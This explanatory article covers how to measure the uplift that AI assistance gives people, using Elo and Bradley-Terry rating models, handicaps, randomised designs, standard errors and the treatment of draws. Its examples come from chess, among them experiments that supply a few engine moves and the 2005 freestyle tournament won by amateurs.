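# Measuring the uplift from AI assistance with rating models and handicaps

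## What uplift, ratings and handicaps measure

Uplift is how much access to AI assistance changes a person's performance. Researchers mostly report it as minutes saved or tasks completed, but chess ratings offer another unit. If a player with help from an AI system wins 64 out of 100 games against an equally strong player without it, the help adds about 100 points on the Elo scale, the rating system that chess federations use. With the AI, the player performs roughly as well as someone rated 100 points higher does without it.

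A handicap is another way to express the same quantity. An experimenter can take away some of the assisted player's thinking time, or a pawn, until the two sides score equally again, and then report the size of that handicap instead of the player's wins. Neither method has much of a track record for measuring AI assistance, and the result means little unless it is clear which conditions the experimenter compared.

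### Uplift as a causal difference

The comparison behind the word "uplift" is with something nobody can observe: the same person, doing the same task at the same moment, without the AI. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a proposed set of standards for experiments that give AI access to people at random, defines this difference as a treatment effect. The guidelines prefer that term because "uplift" presupposes improvement, whereas AI access may leave performance unchanged or make it worse. The objection is fair, but a minus sign meets it. An assisted player who scores only 36 out of 100 against an equal has an uplift of about −100 points. (In AI safety the word often has a narrower use, for the help that an AI system might give someone who wants to build a weapon. The underlying question, whether access makes a person more capable, is the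 same.)

A study also has to fix its estimand, the exact quantity it will estimate, before it collects data. Under the guidelines, that means naming the population, treatment, comparator and outcome. In the chess example, a complete claim might be that, among club players in 15-minute games, assignment to three engine suggestions per game caused a gain of 100 Elo points, plus or minus a stated margin, over one month, compared with play without suggestions. The 64 wins support such a claim only if the players were equal beforehand and differed only in the help they received, which depends on the study's design. Access also differs from use, because a player who has the engine but ignores it still counts towards the average effect of access.

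Uplift, ratings and handicaps do not measure how good the AI is by itself. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2026) analysed data from 667 people who answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then with one of two language models. Working alone, people got 55.5% right, GPT-4o got 71%, and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B got 39%. Yet people improved by about 16 percentage points with Llama, even though it scored well below them, and by about 24 with GPT-4o. The uncertainty ranges of these gains overlap, and the gains differ by only about 8 points, compared with a 32-point difference between the models working alone.

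Synergy is a harder test than uplift, because the person and the AI together must outperform both the person alone and the AI alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), a meta-analysis, drew this line between synergy and what it called human augmentation, where the pair need only beat the person. Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026), in *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, put the distinction into symbols. If P(H) is the performance of the human, P(A) that of the AI and P(H+A) that of the pair, then

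$$\Delta_{\text{aug}} = P(H+A) - P(H), \qquad \Delta_{\text{syn}} = P(H+A) - \max\{P(H),\,P(A)\}.$$

The first difference corresponds to uplift if the study design supports a causal interpretation. Chess shows how much uplift and synergy can differ. According to the course notes in the University at Buffalo's *Analyzing Cognitive Tendencies From Chess Data* (2024), only 13 people have ever had a rating of 2,800 or more from FIDE, the international chess federation, while the best chess programs exceed 3,600. A player rated 1,500 who copied every move from such a program would show an uplift of about 2,100 points and no synergy. If the player sometimes overruled the program, synergy would very likely be negative.

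Something similar happens outside chess. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) pooled 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers and found that people with generative AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations on average. In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, the person and AI together did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. So we can't tell from an uplift figure whether the person contributed anything.

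Researchers do not use these terms uniformly. Riedl and Weidmann define synergy as gains from the joint process that neither side's contribution explains alone, including gains from good judgement about whose answer to adopt. They label their headline figures of 16 and 24 points synergy, but these are gains over the person working alone, which are uplift under the definitions above. They run separate tests for whether people were just copying the AI. Direct tests of synergy are also scarce in chess, the game with the best ratings. Of the 84 groups of chess studies that Ciancarini and Pareschi mapped, seven evaluated it.

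### From wins to a scale

A paired comparison is an observation of only which of two sides did better, or that they tied. A chess game is one, and so is a judge's choice between two essays. The standard way to turn many such results into a scale of strength is the Bradley-Terry model. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, trace it to Ernst Zermelo's work on chess in 1928; Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952. Each side i has a positive strength π, and the probability that i beats j is

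$$p_{ij} = \frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i + \pi_j}.$$

With strengths of 16 and 9, for instance, the stronger side wins 16 times in 25, or 64%. The log-odds of a win equal the difference between the two log-strengths. One way to derive the model is to require that odds multiply along a chain. If A beats B at odds of 2 to 1 and B beats C at 3 to 1, then A should beat C at 6 to 1. This property lets a rating system compare people who have never played each other, but it is an assumption about the game. It fails when A reliably beats B, B beats C and C beats A, because no single number per player can fit those results.

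Elo ratings, which the physicist Arpad Elo devised for chess, use the same curve in different units. For a player rated D points above an opponent, the expected score E is

$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-D/400}}, \qquad \text{so that} \qquad D = 400\,\log_{10}\frac{E}{1-E}.$$

A score of 0.64 means odds of 0.64 to 0.36, or 1.78 to 1. The base-10 logarithm of 1.78 is 0.25, and multiplying that by 400 gives 100 Elo points. Statisticians often work in logits, the natural logarithm of the odds, and one logit is about 174 Elo points. The table compares the formula with the official conversion table in the rating regulations of FIDE (2023).

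| Rating difference | Odds for the stronger side | Expected score, Elo formula | Expected score, FIDE table |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 0.500 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 1.78 to 1 | 0.640 | 0.64 |
| 200 | 3.16 to 1 | 0.760 | 0.76 |
| 400 | 10 to 1 | 0.909 | 0.92 |

The scores are expected points rather than chances of winning. A draw counts as half a point, so 50 wins, 28 draws and 22 losses also make 64 out of 100. FIDE's figures and the formula disagree slightly at 400 points because the figures fit a normal curve and the formula is logistic. Hamilton and colleagues note that models built on the two curves usually give very similar results, and near an even score the choice hardly matters. Real games may not follow either curve. Milvang (2024), in *Statistical model for chess tournament simulations*, recalls an analysis of 53,305 tournaments from 2010 to 2014 in which the results did not match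 FIDE's table. This is a reason to distrust uplift estimates based on lopsided scores.

Elo points are useful, even though a percentage is easier to understand, because the same help changes the percentage by different amounts depending on where a player starts. Against an equal, 100 points raise the expected score from 50% to 64%. Against an opponent the player beats at odds of 10 to 1, they raise it from 91% to just under 95%. The gain is 100 points in both cases, if the model holds, but someone who looked only at percentages would conclude that the AI was much less useful in the second.

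Ratings are purely relative. Adding 500 points to everyone in a rating pool, the set of players linked by comparisons, changes no predictions, so two pools can end up on different scales. According to the University at Buffalo notes, ratings on the website Chess.com are more than 200 points above FIDE's overall. If an assisted group were rated on the higher scale and an unassisted group on the lower one, the comparison would show a large "uplift" even if the AI had no effect.

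An anchor is a fixed opponent, task or piece of work that keeps ratings comparable across groups or dates. *Remote Labor Index* (2025), a benchmark that sets AI agents to do freelance projects, fixes its human baseline at 1,000 points. *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?* (2026) rated chess programs written by AI agents. Without a common anchor, the same program rated about 300 points higher under one combination of opponent and time limit than under another. The paper corrected this by using a single time limit and a set of reference programs, two of which had published ratings of 1,820 and 2,150. Labelled strengths still needed calibration, because two settings of the chess program Stockfish that should have been 200 points apart differed by about 100.

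Experimenters can also choose between a running rating and a performance rating. Federations update a player's running rating by adding K × (actual score − expected score), where K sets the step size. FIDE uses K = 20 for most adults rated below 2,400, so a win over an equal adds 10 points. A running rating therefore still reflects old, unassisted games for some time after the help begins. A performance rating is the rating that would predict the score a player achieved against a given set of opponents. It uses only the games in question, so it suits a short experiment better.

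Plenty of work has no opponent, but a question can stand in for one. An item response model estimates a person's ability and a question's difficulty on one scale from right and wrong answers, as if the two had played a game that the person wins by answering correctly. In its simplest form, the Rasch model, the log-odds of a correct answer equal ability minus difficulty. Sigfrid, Fackle-Fornius and Miller (2024), in *Estimating abilities with an Elo-informed growth model*, obtain exactly this formula by rescaling Elo's, with the question in the opponent's seat. Ability equal to difficulty means a 50% chance, as *Measuring student understanding in quantum computing* (2026) explains for a physics test, just as equal ratings do in chess. An AI that raises someone's chance on such a question from 50% to 64% has added 0.58 logits, or 100 Elo points. Questions even have an advantage over human opponents,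 in that they do not improve with practice, so they make natural anchors. (They can leak, of course, and then they become easier.)

### Handicaps

Mori (2016), in *Estimating the Handicap Effect in the Go Game*, describes handicapping as putting the more skilled player at a disadvantage to bring the odds close to even. In Go, a board game in which players surround territory with stones, the weaker player may place extra stones before the stronger one replies, and by convention the number of stones depends on the difference in rank. *Go-Go-Go* (2026), a paper on a version of the game without turns, explains that the gap between two ranks is approximately the number of stones the stronger player must concede to even the chances. A difference in chess ratings does not correspond to a handicap in this way.

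To measure uplift, the experimenter treats the assisted player as the stronger one. The experimenter starts with two equal players, gives one of them the AI, and increases that player's handicap until the score returns to 50%, which is the break-even handicap. Suppose the player who scored 64 out of 100 falls back to 50 when their clock is cut from 15 minutes to 9. The help is then worth six minutes of thinking time, which readers can understand without knowing logarithms. This result also doesn't depend on the shape of the rating curve, because an even score means a rating difference of zero on any curve.

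Converting six minutes into Elo points takes more work, because someone has to find out how much the handicap hurts players who have no AI. A simple tally of past games can mislead badly. In the 895,050 online Go games that Mori collected, the stronger side won more often in games with larger handicaps, since players use large handicaps when the gap in skill is large. By comparing pairs of players just on either side of the cut-off for an extra handicap, Mori estimated that one more step typically shifts the win rate by about 30 percentage points. If the shift runs from 65% down to 35%, it equals roughly 215 points under the Elo formula. Whole steps would then be too coarse to measure help worth 100 points, so a finer handicap is needed. Clock time can vary continuously, and *Go-Go-Go* allows a handicap of any real number.

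A handicap may be worth a different number of rating points when the player has assistance. Losing six minutes hurts someone who has to calculate every variation, but it may barely affect someone who reads the next move off a screen. In that case, converting the break-even handicap into rating points using unassisted games would exaggerate the help. Removing a piece avoids this problem but could create another, since advice may be worth more in a difficult position. The calibration therefore has to include assisted games, or at least a check that the handicap weakens assisted and unassisted players by about the same amount.

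### The evidence available

Repeated searches of the research literature up to late 2026 found no trial of human uplift that combined a rating pool with a calibrated handicap. The nearest human experiment is probably *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), in which people played Othello, a board game on 64 squares, with AI help and then without it. Ninety-seven participants played every round to the end. One of them narrowly won the assisted game with 33 discs, then averaged 24 on two unassisted puzzles, below the median of 28.5. The experiment compares assisted and unassisted play, but it measures performance in discs, and there is no known way to convert a disc count into anything outside that experiment.

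Instead, existing studies each supply a part. Chess experiments can measure the help exactly. In *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?* (2026), a single well-timed suggestion from a strong program raised a weaker program's average score from 0.51 to 0.66, although both players were machines. That is a gain of about 108 Elo points, slightly more than in the opening example. Handicap games like Mori's measure the effect of a disadvantage without involving AI. Long-run rating records, such as those of the chess site Lichess in *Who Benefits from AI?* (2024), follow people who have an AI analyse their games afterwards, so they are more relevant to learning than to assisted play.

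Outside board games, experiments like Riedl and Weidmann's use item response models to estimate what people can do alone and with AI. *Remote Labor Index* fits a Bradley-Terry model to evaluators' choices between finished pieces of work. It compares AI agents with one another and with human professionals, but the same method could compare assisted people with unassisted ones. Randomised uplift trials give the strongest evidence that AI access caused a change, but they mostly report the change in minutes or completed tasks, which cannot be converted into rating points without further assumptions.

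## How a rating model isolates the effect of assistance

Moving first in chess is a form of help that rating models can measure. In *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess*, Berg compared White's score with the Elo formula's prediction in about 2.1 million tournament games between players rated 2,000 or more. On average, White scored 0.041 points per game more than predicted. When Berg added 35 points to White's rating in every game, the average error fell to zero, so moving first is worth about 35 Elo points.

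An experimenter can estimate the uplift from an AI system in the same way, by adding a constant to the rating of every assisted player and adjusting it until the predictions are right on average. But colour is an unusually easy case because organisers assign it, nearly everyone plays both colours, and White always faces Black. In a trial of AI assistance, the experimenter has to create those conditions.

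### The assistance and handicap terms

Formally, the constant is an extra term in the Bradley-Terry model. With a handicap term as well, the log-odds that player i beats player j are

$$\log\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}} = (\theta_i + \tau_i a_i) - (\theta_j + \tau_j a_j) + \kappa\, h_{ij}.$$

Here p_ij is the probability that i wins this game. The ability θ is the natural logarithm of the strength π in the original model, and it measures how strong a player is without the AI. The indicator a equals 1 if the player has the AI in this game and 0 otherwise. The uplift τ is how much access to the AI adds to that player's ability. Both θ and τ are in logits, so multiplying them by 174 gives Elo points.

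The handicap h is j's disadvantage minus i's, measured in any suitable unit, such as minutes taken off the clock. The coefficient κ (kappa) is the value of one unit in logits. In the earlier example, taking six minutes off the clock cancelled help worth 100 Elo points. If every minute has the same effect, κ corresponds to 16.7 Elo points, and an assisted player who gives up only three minutes should score 57% against an equally skilled opponent.

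Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, trace the advantage term to a 1977 paper by Davidson and Beaver. The term covers home advantage in sport and order effects in taste tests, where people may prefer whatever they try first. *Inference in a generalized Bradley-Terry model for paired comparisons with covariates* (2025) extends it to other measured circumstances of a contest.

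The simplest model gives every team the same home advantage, which here would mean one τ for all players. Butler and Whelan also describe a version that treats each team as two, with one strength at home and another away. Similarly, the model could treat a person with the AI and the same person without it as two competitors, and the difference between their strengths would be that person's uplift. Butler and Whelan remark that a single home advantage is often consistent with the data, though perhaps only because there are too few games to reveal differences between teams. A trial of AI assistance would probably have the same problem, so estimating an average uplift is more realistic than estimating a separate one for each person.

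### What data are needed

The formula uses only the difference between the two players' ratings. If both players have the AI and it helps them equally, τ is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. Take four players, A, B, C and D, whose ratings without AI are 1,600, 1,500, 1,500 and 1,400. In a first tournament nobody has help, and A scores 76% against D. In a second tournament everyone has help, and A scores 64% against D, which corresponds to a gap of 100 points instead of 200. So D gained 100 points more than A, but the average uplift could still be anything, as the table shows.

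| Average uplift | Uplift of A, B, C and D | A against D, both assisted | B against C, both assisted | B assisted against C unassisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −50, 0, 0, 50 | 64% | 50% | 50% |
| 100 | 50, 100, 100, 150 | 64% | 50% | 64% |
| 300 | 250, 300, 300, 350 | 64% | 50% | 85% |

All three rows fit both tournaments perfectly, even though every player has played with and without the AI, so a crossover design alone is not enough to determine the uplifts. The rows differ only in the last column, where an assisted player meets an unassisted one. If B with the AI scores 64% against C without it, the average uplift is 100 points, and the uplifts of the other three players follow. An anchor would also work. If all four players face the same fixed chess program in both tournaments, the change in each player's score against it shows how much that player gained.

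Running ratings also fail to show an improvement that all players share. As Berg notes, when two players have the same step size K, the winner gains as many points as the opponent loses. If a whole chess club started using an AI in its internal games, its average rating would therefore stay the same, however much better everyone played.

Another problem arises when some people always have the AI and others never do. Suppose A and B are always assisted, C and D never are, and A and B come out 200 points ahead on average. The AI may have added 200 points, or A and B may be better players. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) explain in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, a survey of the statistical theory, that a characteristic which stays the same in all of a competitor's games can be absorbed into that competitor's ability. If a characteristic changes from game to game, as home advantage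 does, an analyst can separate its effect from ability. Otherwise, the analyst must assume that the groups were equally able to begin with. This is reasonable if chance decided who got the AI and the groups are large, but it would be very hard to justify with only four players.

The simplest design that works has two players who take turns with the AI. Say that A is 50 points stronger than B and that the AI is worth 100 points to each. A scores 70% when assisted, a lead of 150 points, and B scores 57% when assisted, a lead of 50. The average of the two leads is 100, and the difference in ability has dropped out. (If the AI helps the two unequally, this average is still their average uplift, but the games do not show who gained more.)

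If the AI always comes with a six-minute penalty, the results show only the uplift minus the effect of the penalty. To isolate the uplift, the experimenter also has to vary the penalty or calibrate it separately.

Finally, the results must not be too one-sided. Butler and Whelan cite Ford's 1957 proof that the estimates are finite only if the competitors cannot be split into two groups, one of which won every game between them. If the assisted players win all their games against the unassisted ones, the best-fitting uplift is infinite. Adding a prior assumption about plausible values makes the estimate finite, but the estimate then depends heavily on that assumption. It is better to handicap the assisted players until they lose some games.

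### Why assignment has to be random

A rating model corrects for the strength of the opponents, but not for a player's reasons for using the AI. Suppose a player uses it only when tired, and that tiredness lowers their performance by 60 points while the AI raises it by 100. The assisted games will then look only 40 points better than the others, even if the model rates every opponent correctly. A player who saves the AI for important games, and tries harder in them, would bias the estimate upwards. Collecting more games would shrink the margin of error but leave the bias unchanged.

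Random assignment removes this problem and is easy to do in a game. The organiser first fixes the pairings and then tosses a coin to decide who gets the AI. The order matters because, as Fang and colleagues point out, the usual theory assumes that who meets whom does not depend on the players' strengths. The organiser should also give the assisted player White and Black equally often. If the assisted player always had White, the estimated uplift would be about 35 points too high.

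Data in *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects* (Glickman, 2025) suggest that an individual's existing rating is a risky substitute for unassisted games as a baseline. The paper analyses 24,888 games from the US Chess Opens of 2006 to 2019, where each player typically had nine games. Players' strengths in the tournament varied around their earlier ratings with a standard deviation of 0.645 logits, or about 112 Elo points. It is therefore not unusual for someone to play 100 points above their old rating, so such a result after they start using an AI could be ordinary variation. Old ratings are still useful in a randomised trial because they make the estimates more precise, and Glickman's model fitted the data far better with them.

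### What a rating point measures

An Elo point does not represent a fixed amount of chess skill. One way to derive the Bradley-Terry formula is to assume that a player's performance in each game equals their ability plus a random amount, that the better performance wins, and that the random amounts follow a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on the right. Berg calculates that the scale of this noise has to be about 174 points, which is one logit. A player rated 2,500 would then perform between 2,229 and 3,049 in 95% of games. The original version of the system used a normal curve, and Elo (1978), in *The Rating of Chessplayers, Past and Present*, set 200 points equal to one standard deviation of an individual's performances.

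The scale therefore measures improvement relative to the randomness of performance. An uplift of 100 points means that the AI raises a player's average performance by half the standard deviation of their performance from game to game. The same improvement adds more points where results are less random. If the standard deviation were half as large, the improvement would add 200 points, and the assisted player would score 76% instead of 64% against an unassisted player of equal skill.

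Changing only what counts as one contest has this effect. A player who wins each game with probability 0.64, without draws, wins a best-of-three match with probability 0.70, which corresponds to 151 points. The player and the AI haven't changed, but a longer match averages out some of the luck.

Comparing uplift across games or kinds of work is therefore risky. *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (Tang, Wang and Jin, 2025) reports that the prediction error of Elo ratings was 0.571 for StarCraft, 0.639 for chess and 0.673 for Scrabble, where guessing 50% every time gives 0.693. Luck in drawing tiles is an obvious reason why Scrabble is hard to predict. There may be others, since results are also hard to predict when a website pairs players of similar strength. Still, an AI that greatly improved Scrabble players' decisions might earn them fewer rating points than a modest aid would in a game without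 luck.

Assistance could also change the noise. An AI might prevent blunders but also talk players out of their best ideas, making them more consistent but no better on average. They would then score more against weaker opponents and less against stronger ones, so a model with a single τ would estimate a gain or a loss depending on whom they played.

### The basic standard error

Suppose an assisted player scores a fraction p in n independent games without draws, against opponents of known strength. The standard error of that fraction is the square root of p(1−p)/n. A small change in p changes the log-odds by 1/(p(1−p)) times as much, so the standard error in logits is

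$$\text{SE} = \frac{1}{p(1-p)}\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n\,p(1-p)}}.$$

In an even contest, the standard error of the estimated uplift is 2 divided by the square root of n, the number of games, in logits. With 100 games it is 0.2 logits, or about 35 Elo points, and with 400 games it is about 17 points. The player who scored 64 out of 100 has an estimated uplift of 100 points with a standard error of 36, so the 95% range runs from roughly 30 to 170. This is enough to show that the AI helped, but it gives only a rough estimate of how much.

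Lopsided contests provide less information. At odds of 10 to 1, the standard error for 100 games is 60 points, and reducing it to 35 takes about 300 games. This is another reason to handicap the assisted player. Measuring uplift through an anchor also gives a less precise estimate for the same number of games. With 100 even games against the anchor in each condition, the uplift is the difference between two uncertain numbers and has a standard error of 49 points. If equally skilled players instead play the 200 games against each other and take turns using the AI, the standard error is 25 points.

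Elo's table of reliability gives a smaller figure for 100 games, 28.3 points. His values equal 283 divided by the square root of n, where 283 points is the standard deviation of the difference between two performances on his scale. That would be the right uncertainty if each game showed the margin by which one player outperformed the other, but a win or a loss shows only which player performed better. Accounting for this on Elo's normal curve brings the figure back to 35 points.

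The formula gives a lower limit in most real trials without draws. It leaves out uncertainty about the opponents' strengths, and it gives the same result for 400 games by four people as for 400 games by 400 people, even though the two are not equivalent if the AI helps some people more than others.

### Running updates and a single fit

Tang and colleagues describe Elo's running update as online gradient descent, which moves an estimate slightly towards a better fit after each new result. This is convenient for a federation, which needs new ratings after every event, but in an experiment the rating takes many games to reflect the full effect of assistance. If a player with K = 20 suddenly receives help worth 100 points and keeps meeting opponents at the player's old level, the rating rises by only 2.8 points per game at first. It has risen by 50 points after about 25 games and by 94 after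 about 100.

An Elo rating never settles, no matter how many games the player has completed. Without draws, chance wins and losses keep it moving with a standard deviation of about 42 points. A smaller K reduces the fluctuation but makes the rating slower to respond to changes in skill. In *The Glicko-2 System for Rating Players in Head-to-Head Competition*, Glickman (2000) also criticizes Elo's system for treating all ratings as equally precise. His own system attaches a measure of uncertainty to each one.

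A single Bradley-Terry fit uses all the games of a trial at once, regardless of their order, to find the abilities and the uplift that make the observed results most probable. Butler and Whelan describe the solution for home advantage, in which each team's expected number of wins equals its actual number, and the expected total of home wins equals the actual total. Similarly, for a common uplift, the assisted players' total expected wins must equal their total actual wins. This is the same as Berg's adjustment for White, except that the fit adjusts the players' ratings at the same time.

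A performance rating also avoids the lag, but it is usually calculated as if the opponents' old ratings were accurate. Ismail (2024), in *Performance Rating Equilibrium*, shows how much this can matter by solving for all players' ratings together. At a nine-round tournament in Palma de Mallorca in 2017, Dmitry Jakovenko had a conventional performance rating of 2,824 and Levon Aronian had 2,821. In the joint solution, Aronian was ahead by 2,857 to 2,840 because his opponents had played better than their old ratings implied. The two methods differed by up to 42 points for a single player. In a trial where opponents sometimes have the AI as well, their old ratings would be wrong by the amount the AI improves their play, which is what the trial is meant to measure.

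Using a single fit requires assuming that abilities stay constant during the trial, which is plausible over a few weeks but much less so over several years.

### Draws

Butler and Whelan note that counting a draw as half a win violates the model's assumption of two possible outcomes, but can work well in practice if the aim is only to estimate strength. The main alternative is a model that Davidson proposed in 1970, in which the three outcomes have probabilities in the ratio

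$$\text{win} : \text{draw} : \text{loss} = \pi_i : \nu\sqrt{\pi_i\pi_j} : \pi_j.$$

The parameter ν (nu) sets how common draws are. The odds of a win against a loss are the ratio of the two strengths, as in the original model.

The treatment of draws changes the size of the uplift. For the earlier score of 50 wins, 28 draws and 22 losses, counting a draw as half a win gives an uplift of 100 points with a standard error of 30. Davidson's model uses the odds of 50 to 22 and gives 143 points with a standard error of 44. Both estimates are a little more than three standard errors from zero, so the evidence is almost equally strong, but the numbers are in different units. Researchers therefore need to decide how to treat draws before a trial starts, and readers should not compare figures from the two methods.

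Draws become more of a problem as players improve. In Berg's database, between 35% and 55% of games between equally rated people ended in a draw, and the share rose with rating. Among chess programs rated above 2,900, the share ranged from 46% to 84%. If the AI lifts everyone to a level where 60% of games are drawn, and the ratio of wins to losses stays at 50 to 22, the assisted player scores only 58%. When a draw counts as half a win, the measured uplift falls from 100 points to 55.

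Glickman's 2025 paper extends Davidson's model so that both the draw rate and White's advantage can grow with the players' average strength. On the US Open data, the extended model fits clearly better than one that holds both constant. Its estimates imply that 24% of games between two average players are drawn, compared with about 28% between two players who are each about 350 points stronger. (The paper prints 49% instead of 28%, but this does not follow from its formula.) White's share of decisive games between equal players grows only slightly, from 54.5% at the average level to 55.4% at the higher one.

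### How well the assumptions hold in chess

Elo ratings predict tournament results reasonably well. Elo compared actual and expected scores for 1,514 players in large 12-round US tournaments. About 65% finished within one and a half points of their expected score, compared with the roughly 61% his table gives for chance alone. The errors are therefore about as large as luck alone would produce, although this comparison tests ratings in general and provides little evidence about the exact shape of the curve.

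Berg's larger sample does show errors in the formula's shape. Human underdogs score more than the formula predicts, and the difference grows with the rating gap. Berg estimates that a player rated 2,400 with White against Magnus Carlsen, then rated 2,872, would score what the formula predicts for someone rated 2,573. This estimate includes the advantage of playing White, and Berg warns that it may be less accurate at such extremes. Chess programs show the opposite pattern, with favorites scoring more than predicted. A program rated 3,400 with White against one rated 3,200 scores as if it were rated 119 points higher, and only about 39 of those points come from moving first.

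People who use an AI fall between these two groups, and nobody knows in advance which pattern they will follow. If the assisted side is the favourite, the uplift would look too small under the human pattern and too large under the computer pattern. Both errors are small when the contest is nearly even, so using a handicap to even the contest also reduces them.

Tang and colleagues tested the Bradley-Terry model on eight datasets, including online chess games by 185,000 players. They estimated ratings from one part of the games and checked whether adding these ratings to the model improved its fit to the rest, which it should not do if the model is correct. The fit improved in all eight datasets, and for chess the probability of such a result if the model were correct was below one in ten billion. With so many games, however, even a trivial flaw could produce such a result. The test is also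 limited because the model already includes the difference between two players' ratings, so the only new information is their sum. If the data list White first, an unmodelled advantage for White could be enough to produce the result.

The size of a rating model's errors is what matters for measuring uplift, and Elo's errors can be close to those of a more complex model. Tang and colleagues compared Elo ratings with a system that gives each player several numbers instead of one and can represent rock-paper-scissors cycles. For chess, the prediction error was 0.6391 with Elo and 0.6387 with the more complex system. They attribute Elo's success partly to sparse data. With 100 players, there are 4,950 possible pairings but only 99 differences in strength to estimate, so a simple model can make better use of a limited number of games. In simulations with many games per player, the more complex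 systems predicted better when the data did not follow the Bradley-Terry model.

*Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) found cycles in a billion chess games between people, and they were most common among players rated about 1,300 to 1,700. Most players are in this range, so cycles may be more common there partly because there are more people and styles. This is a problem for a trial of AI assistance, because many volunteers would come from the same range. *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (2024) shows that the final ratings in a game with cycles depend on who plays whom. An AI that is good at refuting one style of opening would seem more useful if the assisted players happened to meet more people who play that way. Giving assisted and unassisted players the same mix of opponents keeps the comparison fair, but the estimate then applies only to that mix.

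All these checks concern people without AI, or programs without people. Whether one number can describe a person who has an AI is an open question. It might not if, for instance, the AI is excellent in the opening and the person has to manage the endgame alone. *Modelling Competitive Sports* (2017) suggests looking for such problems by adding a second factor to the ratings and seeing whether predictions improve. In a trial with a few hundred games, a cruder check is more practical. The analyst can estimate the uplift separately against weaker and stronger opponents, and report both figures if they differ by much more than their standard errors.

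## Chess experiments and tournaments with computer help

Chess programs outplay every human and can provide help one move at a time, so an experimenter can control the amount of assistance more precisely in chess than in most other activities. There are also records of tournaments in which people used programs freely, though nobody controlled what help they had.

### A few moves from a stronger program

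In *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?*, Daniel Keren measured how a player's score changes with the number of moves that a strong program can supply. Two copies of the chess program Stockfish played each other at a strength setting of 1,500, the level of a person who is past the beginner stage. A third copy, set to 3,190, could replace up to a fixed number of White's moves with its own. Each average score comes from a million games, which brings the standard error below one Elo point. The table shows the gains over White's score without help.

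| Help available to White | Average score | Gain in Elo points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.515 | 0 |
| 1 move at a random time | 0.512 | −2 |
| 5 moves at random times | 0.585 | 49 |
| 1 move, threshold rule | 0.656 | 102 |
| 2 moves, threshold rule | 0.762 | 192 |
| 3 moves, threshold rule | 0.838 | 275 |
| 4 moves, threshold rule | 0.907 | 385 |
| 1 move, look-ahead rule | 0.705 | 141 |
| 2 moves, look-ahead rule | 0.822 | 255 |

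Under the threshold rule, the helper compared its own move with the moves White was likely to play, and stepped in if its own raised White's expected score by a preset amount. With only one move available, the best threshold was 0.205. Under the look-ahead rule, the helper stepped in only if helping now promised at least as much as waiting for a later opportunity. (The 108 points given earlier for one move under the threshold rule came from rounded scores. The small loss from one random move is more than chance should produce, so the runs may have differed slightly in some other way, and gaps of two or three points mean little.)

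One move given under the look-ahead rule was worth almost three times as much as five moves given at random times, although the same program supplied all of them. Uplift depends on the timing of help as well as its quality. Help at random times is presumably worth less because a weak player often finds a reasonable move anyway, or soon loses the advantage from a better one.

Keren describes diminishing returns from each extra move. Under the threshold rule, the four moves add 0.141, 0.106, 0.076 and 0.069 to the average score, but in Elo points they add 102, 90, 83 and 110, so the rating rises almost linearly. The scores flatten mainly because they cannot exceed 1. If the same held for people, an experimenter could adjust the help in steps of roughly 100 points, much as one adjusts a time handicap. The Elo gain from the fourth move is the least certain, because the Elo formula fits real games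 worst when scores are lopsided.

These gains are the effect of having help available, whether or not all of it was used. When three moves were available, only 44% of games used all three. The helper also decided when to step in, and it could simulate what White was about to play. A person who has to ask for help must first notice that they are about to make a mistake, which may be hardest for the people who need help most. A description such as "one suggestion per game" is therefore incomplete unless it also specifies who chooses when the suggestion comes.

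People would probably gain less than the programs did. Keren compared how well programs and people on the chess site Lichess, both rated about 1,500, turned good positions into points. From positions at move 30 with an expected score of 0.75, the programs scored 0.81 and the people 0.64. The average shortfall across positions was about 0.08. Subtracting it from the score of 0.705 lowers the estimated gain from one well-timed move from 141 Elo points to about 78. This correction is rough, because people's mistakes also differ from those of a weakened program, and some might give a helper better opportunities.

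The experiment also tested only one pairing of strengths. A player rated 2,500 makes fewer large mistakes, so one move from the same helper might add much less.

### The amateurs who won in 2005

Entrants in freestyle tournaments could use any help they wanted, including programs, databases, books and other players, or let a program play alone. The PAL Group of Abu Dhabi and the German magazine *Computer-Schach und Spiele* sponsored eight of these tournaments online between 2005 and 2008, and the most famous result came from the first.

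*Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005), published by ChessBase, whose server hosted the games, describes a main tournament with 43 entrants. A team called ZackS, which had won the qualifier with 6 points out of 7, scored 6.5 out of 8 and finished a point ahead of the field. Hydra, a purpose-built chess machine, scored 3.5 with 16 processors and no human involvement. A newer version with 32 processors and a human operator scored 4, but its makers had installed it two days before the event and not fully tested it.

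ZackS then won three knock-out matches. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) identified the team as two amateurs from New Hampshire, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, with US ratings of 1,685 and 1,398. They used three ordinary computers. In the final they beat the grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov 2.5–1.5. Dobrov also used computers and worked with a colleague rated above 2,600.

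Garry Kasparov, the former world champion who initiated this kind of chess, drew the general lesson, quoted in *AI in Chess* (2026), that "weak human + machine + better process" beat both a strong computer alone and a strong human with a machine and an inferior process.

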